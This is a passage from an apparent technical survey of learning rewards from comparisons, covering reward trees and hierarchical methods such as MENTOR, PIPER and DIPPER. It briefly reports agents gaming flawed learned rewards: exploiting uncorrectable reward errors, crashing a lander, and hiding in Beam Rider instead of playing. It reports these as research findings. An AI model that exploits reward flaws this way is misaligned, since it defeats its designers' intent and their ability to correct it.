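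In a separate experiment, one person gave feedback while the agent was learning. When the program stopped updating the reward after 100 trajectories, agents in the maze and the landing task first improved and then got worse, because they exploited flaws in the reward that could no longer be corrected. Spreading the same number of answers over more of the training largely fixed this. The first landing tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed, while the later tree penalised descending too fast.

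#### Accuracy against neural networks

In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) compared trees with neural networks on three simulated flying tasks: joining another jet in formation, chasing it and approaching a runway. They also changed how the tree grows, so that each split corrects as many wrongly predicted comparisons as possible. Every method received 1,000 simulated comparisons of 200 trajectories. The table gives the median shortfall in performance over ten runs, where 0% means as good as training on the true reward and 100% means no better than acting at random.

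| Reward model | Follow | Chase | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0% | −3% | 1% |
| Tree, new splitting rule | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Tree, original splitting rule | 28% | 13% | 6% |

The networks did best on all three tasks, but the better trees were close on two of them. Trees did worst on Follow, whose true reward is a simple weighted sum. A tree can only approximate a smooth slope in steps, so it is better suited to the sudden penalties in the other tasks. The researchers acknowledge that this explanation is a guess, since there were only three tasks.

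On Follow and Land, the trees with the new rule were better than the networks at predicting which side of each comparison was preferred, but they produced worse agents. Accuracy on comparisons therefore doesn't reliably predict how useful a reward will be for training. Neither kind of model performed much worse until more than about 20% of the answers were wrong. All the answers were simulated because, according to *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023), collecting enough preferences from pilots would have been costly and hard to organise.

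#### What a tree shows

The best tree for the chasing task had 17 leaves. The true reward favoured a distance of 20 from the other jet and heavily penalised altitudes below 50. The tree included the altitude limit, and agents trained on it broke the limit in only 8 of 500 flights. But its lowest distance threshold was 43.3, so it did not distinguish a distance of 20 from one of 40. An engineer could see this gap by reading the tree, without running the agent.

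The tree also let the researchers trace rewards, including mistaken ones, back to the labeller's answers. Neural networks offer no comparable way to do this. One leaf gave a high reward for being far from the other jet, which made no sense. It held a single moment from one otherwise excellent flight. The low reward for flying below the limit came from four flights. The labeller compared flights that entered this region with flights that visited the neighbouring, higher region instead, and preferred the higher flight in all 49 comparisons.

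#### Trees that gradient descent can train

Trees of this kind need a list of meaningful measurements, and raw images don't come with one. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, replaced each yes-or-no test with a probability of going left or right. The reward is then an average over the leaves,

$$\hat r(x) = \sum_{\ell} P_\ell(x)\, q_\ell$$

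where $P_\ell(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ reaches leaf $\ell$, and $q_\ell$ is the reward there. This function is smooth, so gradient descent can fit the whole tree with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. After training, a designer can keep the average or use only the most probable leaf. The single leaf is easier to interpret, because each reward then follows from a few decisions.

Kalra and Brown first trained a four-leaf tree as the reward for balancing a pole on a moving cart. The simulated labeller favoured keeping the pole upright and the cart within the limits of its track. In the training data, the pole nearly always fell long before the cart left the track, so the comparisons gave little evidence that the limits mattered. Agents trained with the single-leaf reward scored a perfect 200, and those with a neural reward averaged 156. When the cart started at the edge of the track,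 the scores fell to 8 and 21, compared with 172 with the true reward. Both learned rewards had the same flaw, but it was visible in the tree's diagram before any agent was trained, because the diagram had no clear test of the cart's position.

On grids of handwritten digits, where the digit determined the reward, the averaged tree reached 98% of the best possible return with four digits and 97% with ten, compared with 99.5% and 98% for the neural networks. Using only the most probable leaf reduced the tree's results to 95% and 93%. The ten-digit tree had four levels of decisions, and the researchers found it hard to say what each one did.

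Atari games were even harder. The table shows the average of the middle half of the scores, which limits the effect of a few lucky runs. The researchers trained each tree with and without a rule that encouraged the use of both sides of every fork, and the table gives the better result.

| Reward model | Breakout | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, average of leaves | 29 | 95 |
| Tree, most probable leaf | 17 | 64 |
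| Neural network | 49 | 255 |

The trees still revealed mistakes. In Breakout, the tree rewarded screens with many missing bricks instead of the moment the ball hits a brick. In Beam Rider, a yellow flash appears when the player destroys an enemy or loses a life, and the tree gave no reward for it. Some agents then hid at the side of the screen and never fired. Agents trained with the neural reward did the same, but the researchers discovered this only after training them.

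## People's judgements of subgoals and skills

HERON and reward trees change how a program scores behaviour but don't divide the agent's task into parts. If the task has natural parts, a person can judge those instead, for example by saying which subgoal the agent should aim for next or which of two completed options turned out better.

### Why judge the parts of a task

Suppose a task takes 200 steps and each option lasts 20, so a flat agent makes 200 decisions per attempt and a higher-level policy makes 10. When a person prefers one whole attempt to another, a flat method has to spread the credit over 200 actions, but a method that scores options spreads it over only 10 choices. If the person instead compares two possible choices at a single point, such as going to the door or to the window, the answer applies to that one decision.

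Options also provide sensible places to cut the clips. In the 200-step task, a 20-step clip can start at any of 181 steps, but only 10 of those are the start of an option. About 94% of clips cut at random therefore show the end of one option and the beginning of the next, and someone who likes one part and dislikes the other can give only one answer for both.

Feedback on parts of a task can also show which level of the hierarchy went wrong. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* describes a 2018 method by Le and colleagues in which a trainer names the right subgoal if the agent chose a bad one. The trainer corrects individual actions only if the agent chose the right subgoal but carried it out badly. Comparing two subgoals or two results requires less of the trainer than making these corrections.

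These savings apply only to the higher level, because the lower-level policy still has to learn the 20 actions that make up each option. A judgement that the door was the better choice doesn't train it to walk there. Most methods train it with an automatic check of whether it reached the subgoal.

### Comparing completed options

Pinsler, Akrour and colleagues (2018), in *Sample and Feedback Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. The higher-level policy chooses one of three grasp types, such as a pinch, and a place on the object to hold. The lower-level policy for that type then chooses ten numbers that set the hand's position and orientation. After the robot tries to lift the object, a judge compares the result with that of another attempt.

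The program fits two reward models. One scores outcomes, using only how far the object moved horizontally and vertically and how much it rotated. It learns these scores from the comparisons, with a model much like Bradley-Terry. The other predicts the score from the object and the planned motion. The higher-level policy uses these predictions to choose a grasp, with a bonus for grasps whose value is still uncertain. The lower-level policies learn to produce higher-scoring outcomes. Pinsler and colleagues reason that people judge what happened to the object, not the settings of the hand, so a model with three inputs should need fewer answers than one that covers every possible motion.

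The first test used a robot arm that threw a ball at a target from either the left or the right of a hilly landscape. After 500 throws, the robot chose the better side 97% of the time. Without the outcome model, when the program learned directly from the motion settings, it chose correctly 75% of the time. The program requested a comparison only when the expected change to the outcome model exceeded a set threshold. Raising this threshold reduced the number of comparisons in 200 throws from about 60 to about 10, while the average reward fell only from about 2.05 to 1.85.

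The design favoured the outcome model, however, because the researchers gave it as inputs exactly the two quantities in the true reward, the ball's distance from the target and its launch speed. A third version of the agent had no choice of options and always threw from the left. It did worse, but the reward penalises fast throws, so an agent that can't choose the nearer side is at a disadvantage however it learns.

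In the grasping task, the success rate rose from 58% to 89% over 250 attempts, averaged over three runs. Most of this gain came from the lower level, so preferences about the outcomes of options mainly improved how the robot carried out each grasp. The higher-level policy chose the right grasp type almost every time from the start, because a separate program matched each object's shape to earlier successful grasps. The policy's choices got worse while the reward models were learning, then recovered. Each attempt contained only one option, so neither experiment tested whether such preferences help an agent put several options in sequence. Although the paper's title mentions human preferences, a program generated every answer from a known reward with added noise.

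*Skill Preferences* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) used human feedback both to build the options and to combine them. Its skills are short, reusable behaviours that a program extracts from recorded demonstrations. Clumsy or pointless movements in the recordings would carry over into the skills, so the method learns which recorded behaviour people prefer and gives it more weight. It then uses further feedback to train an agent to combine the skills into a longer task. In a simulated kitchen, the agent did substantially better than leading preference-based methods without skills and leading skill-based methods without preferences. The improvement over skill-based methods supports the use of feedback, but the improvement over preference-based methods is harder to interpret, because an agent with ready-made skills has less to learn, whatever people are asked to judge.

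### Comparing subgoals

Bougie and Ichise (2021), in *Hierarchical learning from human preferences and curiosity*, showed people an image of the current state and images of two possible subgoals, and asked where the agent should go next. People had five seconds to choose one subgoal, call the two equal or decline to compare them. The program fitted a Bradley-Terry score for aiming at each subgoal from a given state, so people compared single higher-level decisions instead of clips. It selected a subgoal for comparison when that subgoal's score was uncertain, and paired it with the subgoal that had the next-highest probability under the higher-level policy.

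The higher-level reward combines the environment's own reward, with a weight of 0.7, and the score learned from the person's answers, with a weight of 0.3, so the agent can overrule a bad suggestion if following it earns no reward from the environment. The lower-level policy gets +1 for reaching its subgoal and −1 for failing, plus a curiosity bonus for seeing unfamiliar states. The program also finds the subgoals itself, by looking for states that were once unfamiliar and that the agent now visits regularly.

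Three friends and colleagues of Bougie and Ichise answered the questions, after spending an hour trying out each task. They answered 50 to 200 questions on grid puzzles, up to 750 on simulated robotics and up to 3,000 on Atari games. At five seconds each, 3,000 answers take about four hours. Bougie and Ichise say that asking about subgoals reduces the feedback needed by several orders of magnitude compared with asking about clips. These totals don't suggest a reduction on that scale, since Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons on their robotics tasks and 5,500 on Atari, without any reward from the environment. But Bougie and Ichise chose harder tasks, including Montezuma's Revenge, a game where rewards are extremely rare. They report much faster learning than with ordinary hierarchical methods, and much less human effort than with demonstrations.

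Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2024) later had less success with the method. In *MENTOR*, they struggled to get it to settle on a good policy, so they added hindsight relabelling, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at reaching wherever the agent ended up. Even with this addition, the method did worse on a block-pushing task than an agent that used hindsight relabelling without human feedback. Zhou and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so this is weaker evidence than an independent replication.

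#### Limiting the distance to a subgoal

MENTOR also learns from comparisons of subgoals, but each alternative is a state together with a subgoal, and the two states can differ. The person chooses the pair that looks more helpful for reaching the final goal $G$, and the program fits a Bradley-Terry score $\hat r(s,g,G)$. The higher-level policy then maximises

$$\hat r(s,g,G) - \alpha \max\big(d(s,g) - k,\; 0\big)$$

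Here $d$ is the estimated distance from the agent to the subgoal, and $k$ is the distance the lower-level policy can currently cover. A subgoal within $k$ carries no penalty, and one beyond it is penalised in proportion to the excess. The program learns $d$ from the number of steps between states in the agent's recordings, and assigns the maximum distance to any subgoal the agent failed to reach. It raises $k$ when the agent reaches most of its subgoals and lowers it when the agent fails too often. It also adjusts $\alpha$ automatically, because fixed values made learning slow or unstable.

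Zhou and colleagues tested MENTOR on five robot-arm tasks and a navigation task, with five runs of each. It learned faster than all the baselines, including PEBBLE, a flat preference-learning method that rarely learned anything useful. It is hard to tell from this comparison how much asking about subgoals helped, because MENTOR also had a two-level policy, hindsight relabelling and a separate policy for exploring.

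Removing the feedback from MENTOR gives a cleaner comparison. Without labels, the agent needed 3,522 episodes on average to succeed every time. With 10 labels every 100 episodes, or about 180 in total, it needed 1,820. With 50 labels every 25 episodes, it needed 1,406 but used about 2,800 labels. Most of the benefit therefore came from the first couple of hundred labels.

A script supplied nearly all of these labels. People labelled only two of the tasks, in one run each, and disagreed with the script 10% to 20% of the time. The agent learned at a similar speed with either source of labels. Two runs are too few to establish Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that scripts could stand in for people in their other experiments.

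When people taught a simulated robot to do backflips, their comparisons defined the goal. In these two studies, Bougie and Ichise's agent already had a reward from the environment and MENTOR's already had a target position, so people's answers mainly helped the agent find its way to a known goal. Mistaken answers are therefore less serious. When Zhou and colleagues test a trained agent, its lower-level policy pursues the final goal by itself, so a poor judgement of subgoals can slow down training but does not directly affect the finished behaviour. Because the goals were already specified, these experiments also provide little evidence about learning what a person wants.

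### Building a long plan from short judgements

Some outputs are too long for anyone to judge as a whole. In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Yan and Lipton (2024) ask whether reliable judgements of short pieces are enough to train an agent on a long task. "Scalable oversight" means supervising AI systems whose work is too large or difficult for people to check directly. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

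The task consists of $H_h$ pieces of $H_l$ steps each. Yan and Lipton assume that a person gives reliable feedback only on sequences of at most $\max(H_h, H_l)$ items. In the 200-step example, $H_h = 10$ and $H_l = 20$, so the person can judge one 20-step piece or a plan of 10 subgoals, but not all 200 steps. With two levels, someone who can judge $n$ items at a time can cover a task of at most $n^2$ steps, so a limit of 20 items allows for a task of up to 400 steps.

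Yan and Lipton use the example of writing a long argumentative essay. The higher-level policy chooses the next argument, and the lower-level policy writes it out. A known function turns each choice into a subgoal, which here is the essay so far with the new argument added. They assume that every subgoal is reachable, meaning that some lower-level policy reaches it with certainty.

#### The reward for each piece

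A lower-level policy that only maximises the reward within its own piece may finish somewhere that ruins the rest of the task. It can't work out how much the rest is worth, so Yan and Lipton add a large bonus for finishing at the subgoal:

$$r_l = r(s,a) + \kappa \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{last step of the piece, and the agent is at its subgoal}]$$

The ordinary reward $r$ lies between 0 and 1 at each step, so the whole task is worth at most $H_hH_l$, which is 200 in the example. The bonus $\kappa$ is at least $2H_hH_l$, or 400, because the proof allows for losing the task's full value twice when the agent misses a subgoal, once as a real loss and once through the error in the agent's optimistic estimate of what would follow.

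Suppose one policy earns the full 20 points within its piece but misses its subgoal 10% of the time. Its expected total is $20 + 0.9 \times 400 = 380$. A policy that earns nothing within its piece but always reaches its subgoal gets 400, so the agent prefers it. With these numbers, no reward earned within the piece can make up for missing the subgoal more than 5% of the time.

#### Numerical feedback

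In the first version of the problem, the person gives a numerical reward for each step of a piece. The learner keeps an optimistic estimate of how much reward each piece could bring and lowers it after failures to reach the subgoal. It plans backwards from the end of the task, assuming that the lower-level policy will reach every subgoal. This keeps the planning problem stable while the lower-level policies are still changing. The agent then carries out the plan, receives the person's ratings and updates the policy for each piece it attempted.

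Yan and Lipton measure performance by regret, the total reward the agent loses over $K$ attempts compared with the best possible plan built from the same subgoals. They prove that, with high probability, regret is at most the sum of the regrets on the separate pieces, plus a term that grows with the square root of the number of times the agent attempts each piece, ignoring logarithmic factors. Errors on different pieces therefore add rather than multiply. With a standard algorithm for each piece, total regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt K$, so quadrupling the number of attempts halves the average loss per attempt.

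Adding up the ratings of the pieces gives the value of the plan, so the person never has to judge the whole plan. The bound depends mainly on the number of different kinds of piece. It grows with the square root of this number, so it is about ten times as large for 100 kinds as for one. A maze of identical rooms is much easier in this respect than an essay in which every argument is new.

The result depends on numerical ratings meaning the same thing in every piece. Someone who rates every introduction generously and every conclusion strictly would mislead this learner about which pieces are worth including. Pinsler and colleagues chose comparisons because people find them easier to give reliably than scores.

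#### Comparative feedback

If a person only compares attempts at the same subgoal, no number of answers will show which subgoal they value more. For example, a household robot might have to choose between loading the dishwasher and vacuuming, after a person has compared different ways of doing each. Any value that all ways of vacuuming share cancels out of these comparisons, so the answers are the same whether vacuuming is worth 10 points more than loading or 10 points less. A learner that always makes the same choice from the same answers will be wrong in one of these cases and lose 10 points. An unknown constant does no harm in a flat reward, but here it can differ between subgoals.

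Comparing a clip of loading with a clip of vacuuming could reveal the difference under the Bradley-Terry model, though the question is harder to answer. Yan and Lipton also let the person compare whole plans, each a sequence of higher-level choices. The person then has to assume how well the agent would carry out each plan. If they judge plans by the agent's present skills, they have to keep track as those skills improve. Imagining that the agent executes every subgoal perfectly is easier, but it leads them to overrate plans that the agent still carries out badly.

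The table shows how fast the guaranteed loss shrinks as the number of lower-level comparisons, $N_l$, and plan comparisons, $N_h$, increases.

| Comparisons of plans | Guaranteed loss, up to constants | Increase in $N_l$ that halves its part of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Based on present skills | $N_l^{-1/2} + N_h^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| Based on perfect execution | $N_l^{-1/4} + N_h^{-1/2}$ | 16 times |
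| Not needed | $N_l^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |

The last row applies when comparisons of short pieces already cover everything that distinguishes the plans. In that case, Yan and Lipton advise against asking about plans.

These guarantees also require the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, people to answer according to the Bradley-Terry model, and the learner to have a good simulator of the environment. The researchers also assume that instructions can make people value reaching the subgoal as highly as the theory requires. With a bonus of 400, the log-odds of preferring a piece that reaches its subgoal over one that doesn't are at least 380, so people would practically never choose the one that misses. Christiano and colleagues, by comparison, treated one answer in ten as random. The rates also leave out constants, one of which grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards,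 and a large bonus makes that range much wider. The rates therefore show how the three schemes compare as data accumulate, but not how many answers a real project would need.

### Good subgoals that the agent cannot reach

Yan and Lipton assume that every subgoal is reachable, but a person comparing subgoals may not know what the agent can do. Zhou and colleagues suspect that people tend to prefer subgoals close to the final goal, even when the agent has no chance of reaching them yet.

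In their navigation task, the agent starts in the bottom right of four rooms and has to go through the two rooms on the left to reach the room directly above. Without the distance limit, the higher-level policy soon placed its subgoals near the final goal, and the lower-level policy learned little from failing to reach them. With the limit, the subgoals moved from room to room along the route. On two of the robot-arm tasks, removing the limit made learning slower and less stable.

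This shows that the problem can occur, but not how often people cause it. In the five robot-arm tasks, the script always preferred the subgoal with the shorter straight-line distance to the final goal, so it was certain to make the mistake that the researchers attribute to people. A person who thought about the agent's abilities might need the limit less. Bougie and Ichise's simulated labeller, by contrast, chose the subgoal that had led to the higher average return in the agent's own experience. It therefore took into account the agent's abilities, which their human volunteers could only guess at.

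A limit on distance also doesn't exclude nearby subgoals that need a skill the agent lacks, such as turning a stiff key. MENTOR can learn to treat such a subgoal as distant, but only after the agent has tried and failed. *PIPER* (2024) replaces a person's guesses with preferences supplied by a program, with the aim of producing subgoals that the lower-level policy can reach.

### Good pieces that spoil the whole

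The other danger is that a person approves a way of doing one part of a task that makes the rest harder. Suppose a robot can finish the first of its ten options in two ways. One earns 15 points but leaves a cup at the edge of the table, where the robot later knocks it off, so the other nine options earn only 50, for a total of 65. The other earns 10 points and puts the cup in a safe place, and the remaining options earn 150, for a total of 160. Someone who sees only the first option and judges it by its own reward will prefer the way with the lower total more than 99% of the time.

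Yan and Lipton's bonus prevents this if the subgoal specifies where the cup should be. In their theory, a subgoal is a complete state of the environment, so it includes every detail that could matter later. Subgoals used in practice are much less precise. In Bougie and Ichise's Atari experiments, the agent counted as having reached a subgoal when at least 20% of the pixels in a box on the screen had changed. This kind of check can't distinguish a cup at the edge of the table from one in the middle, and a person who sees only a still image of the subgoal may miss the difference too.

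Adding more context to each question would help people notice such problems, but it undermines the reason for dividing the task. To judge whether the seventh argument in an essay repeats the second, someone has to know what the second one was. Yan and Lipton's limit applies to the length of the new piece, not to the state it starts from, which in their example is the whole essay so far. If people have to read all of that before each answer, they face the same burden as before. If they read only a summary, the result depends on whether the summary includes the right details. Short judgements are therefore most reliable when people can judge a piece without knowing much about what came before it, as with a grasp or a trip across a room.

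The choice of subgoals also limits how well the agent can perform. Yan and Lipton measure regret only against the best plan that uses the given subgoals, so an agent can have almost no regret and still write a poor essay if the outline allows only poor arguments. They suggest trying several sets of subgoals and favouring those that give better results. This can find the best of the sets tried, but someone still has to propose a good one.

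## Subgoal comparisons labelled without a person

Training both levels of an agent at once is hard because the value of a subgoal depends on how well the lower-level policy can pursue it, which changes throughout training. Some methods use subgoal comparisons to make this training more stable. A program usually labels the comparisons, because the designer has already specified the goal and only wants the agent to reach it sooner.

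### Why two-level training is unstable

Suppose a robot can aim for a door or a table. Reaching the door leads to a reward of 10, reaching the table leads to 4, and missing either one earns nothing.

| Stage of training | Reaches the door | Return from choosing the door | Reaches the table | Return from choosing the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 2.0 | 90% | 3.6 |
| Late | 95% | 9.5 | 99% | 4.0 |

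The table is the better choice early and the door is better later, although neither the task nor the subgoals have changed. A policy that learned only from new attempts could adapt to this. But many algorithms also learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they reuse so that they need fewer new attempts. If the buffer holds 900 early attempts and 100 late ones for each subgoal, the average return is 2.75 for the door and 3.64 for the table. The higher-level policy will then keep choosing the table, even though the door's return is now more than twice as high.

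Researchers call this non-stationarity. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formalizes it by treating the higher level as its own decision process, in which the rewards and transitions depend on the lower-level policy. A transition here is the move from the state where the agent receives one subgoal to the state where it receives the next. The lower-level policy has a similar problem, because the higher level keeps changing which subgoals it sets.

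Unreachable subgoals make the problem worse, as they did in MENTOR's navigation task. If every attempt fails in the same way, the lower-level policy gets no signal about which actions were useful, so it stops improving and the subgoals stay unreachable.

Two well-known remedies edit the replay buffer. Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC) replaces the subgoal in each record with the state that the agent actually reached. If the agent was sent to the door but stopped halfway down the corridor, the edited record shows a successful attempt to reach that spot. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) points out that this works only if the higher-level reward doesn't depend on the path the lower level takes, which rules out a penalty for bumping into walls, for example. HIRO substitutes a subgoal that would explain the recorded actions under the current lower-level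 policy. It allows rewards that depend on the path, but when it replaces "door" with "corridor", the record no longer provides a direct estimate of the value of choosing the door. *S3* (2026) also uses no comparisons, and rewards the higher-level policy for setting subgoals whose outcomes it can predict.

### How PIPER learns a higher-level reward

*PIPER* replaces the shifting reward with one learned from comparisons between higher-level trajectories. Each trajectory lists the state and the chosen subgoal at every higher-level decision. In the maze task, an attempt lasts 225 steps and the higher-level policy sets a subgoal every 15 steps, so an attempt contains 15 higher-level decisions.

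A program labels each pair of trajectories using the task's own sparse reward. Each decision scores 0 if the robot is at the final goal afterward and −1 if it is not. A robot that arrives on its twelfth subgoal and stays there scores −11, and one that never arrives scores −15, so the program labels the first robot's trajectory as preferred. The paper calls this "primitive-in-the-loop" feedback, in contrast to human-in-the-loop feedback, because "primitive" is its term for the lower-level policy.

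Early in training, almost every attempt scores −15, so most comparisons end in a tie. PIPER therefore applies hindsight relabelling to the comparisons, using a place that one of the robots reached as the goal. Suppose only robot A was in a certain doorway after one of its decisions. With that doorway as the goal, A scores −14 and B scores −15, so the program records that A did better for that goal. The reward function takes the goal as an input, so it can be trained on comparisons for many different goals.

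To discourage unreachable subgoals, the program adds a second term to each trajectory's score:

$$\sum_i \Big[-\mathbf{1}(\text{not at the goal after decision } i) + \alpha V^L(s_i, g_i)\Big]$$

Here $V^L(s_i,g_i)$ is the lower-level policy's expected return when it pursues subgoal $g_i$ from state $s_i$. The policy gets a reward of −1 for every step before it reaches the subgoal, so a subgoal five steps away has a value of about −5, and one it can't reach has a much lower value. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much $V^L$ counts.

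PIPER fits a reward network to the labels using a Bradley-Terry model. Whenever it draws a record from the higher level's replay buffer, it replaces the stored reward with one computed by a target network, which is a slowly updated copy of the reward network. This keeps the rewards from jumping each time the reward network is trained on new comparisons.

#### What the small weight implies

The experiments use values of $\alpha$ from 0.0001 down to 0.000001. An attempt at the pick-and-place task lasts 50 steps, so the lower-level policy can lose at most 50 points, which lowers the score by at most 0.005 at $\alpha = 0.0001$. One more decision that ends at the goal raises the score by 1. The estimated values could be larger than the points actually lost, but their totals would have to differ by more than 10,000 to outweigh that decision.

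The labels are therefore almost lexicographic. The program labels the trajectory that spends more decisions at the goal as preferred, and uses reachability only to break ties. Reachability can still have a large effect, because ties are common with sparse rewards and a label that breaks a tie counts as much in training as any other.

#### How much instability it removes

The paper argues that relabelling eliminates the non-stationarity because the learned reward doesn't depend on the changing lower-level policy. This claim is too strong, because the labels depend on where the lower-level policy took the robot. Early in training, a trajectory toward the door will usually fail and lose its comparison, while the same choice would win later. The reachability term also changes as the lower-level policy improves.

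Relabelling also changes only the reward in each record, not the next state, so a record of an early attempt at the door still shows the robot stuck in the corridor. PIPER removes one source of contradiction by scoring old and new records with the same current reward. But it still learns that reward from comparisons that reflect outdated skills, and it still trains the higher-level policy on outdated transitions.

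### PIPER's results

The experiments used five simulated robot-arm tasks: moving through a maze of four rooms, picking up a block and placing it, pushing a block, fitting a hollow block over a post, and opening a microwave door in a kitchen. Every method ran with five random seeds. On every task except the maze, all methods could use one human demonstration, which PIPER used to train the lower-level policy. The paper reports success rates above 50% for PIPER on difficult tasks where most other methods made little progress, and shows the individual results as curves.

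The flat baseline, RFLAT, is a version of PEBBLE with target networks. Like PIPER, it received program-generated labels and used hindsight relabelling. PIPER did much better, but RFLAT has no subgoals, so some of the gain may come from the two-level policy itself.

Two-level agents without preference learning are more informative baselines. PIPER outperformed both HAC and an ordinary two-level agent. The paper's ablations, which remove one component at a time, help to explain why:

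| Component removed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Reachability term | Much worse on pick-and-place and push, slightly worse on the other three tasks |
| Hindsight relabelling | Much slower on pick-and-place and push, slightly worse in the maze and the kitchen |
| Target network for the reward | Less stable training and worse performance |

In the maze and the kitchen, neither the reachability term nor hindsight relabelling made much difference by itself, so the learned reward probably explains much of PIPER's advantage there. On pick-and-place and push, those two components could explain more of the advantage. A very large $\alpha$ hurt performance.

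The program computes each label from the sparse reward and the lower-level values, so the labels add no information. It could have given those numbers to the higher-level policy directly. Any benefit from the comparisons must therefore come from how the fitted network spreads credit over individual decisions or smooths the reward. Training a two-level agent on the same scores, with the same relabelling but no comparisons, would show how much this matters.

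Hand-designed methods beat PIPER on some of the easier tasks. RAPS, whose higher-level policy chooses among pre-programmed movements, did better in the maze, where its only movement was to travel straight to the subgoal. RAPS made no progress on the other four tasks. A flat agent with a carefully designed dense reward, which gives feedback throughout an attempt, also beat PIPER on easier tasks but failed completely in the kitchen.

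### DIPPER: training the higher level directly on comparisons

PIPER learns a reward and then trains a higher-level policy to maximise it. *DIPPER* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) removes the reward-learning step by applying direct preference optimization (DPO) to the higher-level policy. The lower-level policy still learns by ordinary reinforcement learning.

DPO relies on a link between rewards and policies. Suppose the higher-level policy $\pi^H$ maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied, and $\beta$ is the weight of that bonus. The best such policy satisfies

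$$\sum_t r_t = V^H(s_0, g^*) + \sum_t \beta \log \pi^H(g_t \mid s_t, g^*)$$

where $g^*$ is the final goal and $V^H(s_0,g^*)$ is the value of the starting position. The policy's own probabilities therefore indicate how much reward a trajectory earned. When two trajectories start from the same position and have the same final goal, $V^H$ cancels out of the comparison, and the program can put these probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of rewards.

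This derivation has two conditions that are hard to meet here. The experiments randomise the maze walls or block positions, so $V^H$ would not cancel for an arbitrary pair of attempts. The equation also assumes that choosing a subgoal in a given state always leads to the same next state, which is not true while the lower-level policy is changing.

#### The bilevel objective

A later version of the work, *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), derives the objective from a bilevel optimisation problem, in which one optimisation contains another. The higher-level policy has to choose the best subgoals on the condition that the lower-level policy is the best possible one for those subgoals. Enforcing this condition everywhere would be impractical, so the researchers turn it into a penalty on the subgoals that the agent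 actually sets. If trajectory 1 is the preferred one, its comparison adds this to the loss:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\sum_t \big[\beta \log \pi^H(g_t^1 \mid s_t^1, g^*) - \beta \log \pi^H(g_t^2 \mid s_t^2, g^*) - \lambda(\Delta_t^1 - \Delta_t^2)\big]\Big)$$

$$\Delta_t = V^L(s_t,g_t) - V^L_*(s_t,g_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in reward into a probability, as in Bradley-Terry. The two terms with $\beta$ measure how much more likely the policy is to choose the subgoals in trajectory 1 than those in trajectory 2. $V^L$ is the expected return of the current lower-level policy for a subgoal, and $V^L_*$ is that of the best possible lower-level policy. Their difference, $\Delta$, is zero when the current lower-level policy is already optimal for that subgoal and negative otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ controls the size of the penalty.

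The penalty changes how strongly each comparison affects the policy. Suppose the policy finds both trajectories equally likely and $\lambda = 0.2$. If the lower level handles both equally well, the comparison has a weight of 0.50. If $\Delta$ totals −5 over the preferred trajectory's subgoals and 0 over the other's, the weight falls to 0.27, so the policy moves less towards subgoals that the lower level handles badly. If the rejected trajectory has the −5 instead, the weight rises to 0.73 and the policy moves away from that trajectory faster.

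This measures something different from reachability. A subgoal inside a wall is impossible for every lower-level policy, so $V^L$ and $V^L_*$ are equal and the penalty is zero. Finding the exact $V^L_*$ takes too much computation, so the program approximates it with a value estimate given some extra training updates. If the robot has never reached a subgoal, both estimates may stay close to zero, and the penalty will fail to discourage that subgoal as intended. PIPER's term avoids this problem because it lowers the score of any subgoal with a low expected return.

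#### Tasks and results

The bilevel version used four of PIPER's five tasks, leaving out the hollow block, with five seeds and one demonstration for each task except the maze. Its labels came from the sparse reward, as in PIPER, with about 10,000 comparisons per task. The first DIPPER paper shows a human annotator in its method overview, but the later version states that it used no human preference data.

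DIPPER did much better than DPO-FLAT, a single-level agent trained by DPO, which has no subgoals, like RFLAT. Removing the penalty made DIPPER worse, so the penalty helped in practice despite its apparent gap. An intermediate $\lambda$ worked best. When $\lambda$ was too small, the higher-level policy chose subgoals that the lower level couldn't reach, and when it was too large, the policy kept choosing trivial subgoals and never reached the final goal.

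In the maze, HAC, RAPS and another hierarchical method called SAGA all beat DIPPER. On the three harder tasks, DIPPER beat every baseline. The paper claims improvements of up to 40%, whereas its first version claimed success rates above 40%.

DIPPER also outperformed PIPER on all four tasks, but Singh and colleagues had removed PIPER's hindsight relabelling to make the methods more alike. In PIPER's ablation, this component sped up learning substantially on two of the tasks. The result supports training the higher level by DPO instead of through a learned reward, but doesn't show that DIPPER is better than the full PIPER.

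The researchers also tried to measure the two training problems directly. They recorded the average distance between each subgoal and where the robot ended up, and the lower-level policy's expected return for the subgoals it received. DIPPER did well on both measures. These are reasonable tests of whether subgoals are reachable, although an agent that always set subgoals right next to the robot would also do well. Neither measures how much the value of a given subgoal changes during training, so they provide only indirect evidence about non-stationarity.

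### Option rewards from a language model

PIPER's labels can only reflect a goal that a program can already check. A language model can instead compare behaviour from a written description. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) tests this in NetHack, a long, difficult dungeon game that displays short messages about events such as killing a monster or starving.

They gave Llama 2 pairs of these messages and asked it which was better, allowing it to choose neither. They then fitted a reward function to its answers with a Bradley-Terry model. They set low rewards to zero to reduce noise, and lowered the reward for a message each time it reappeared in the same game so that the agent wouldn't keep triggering the same event for reward.

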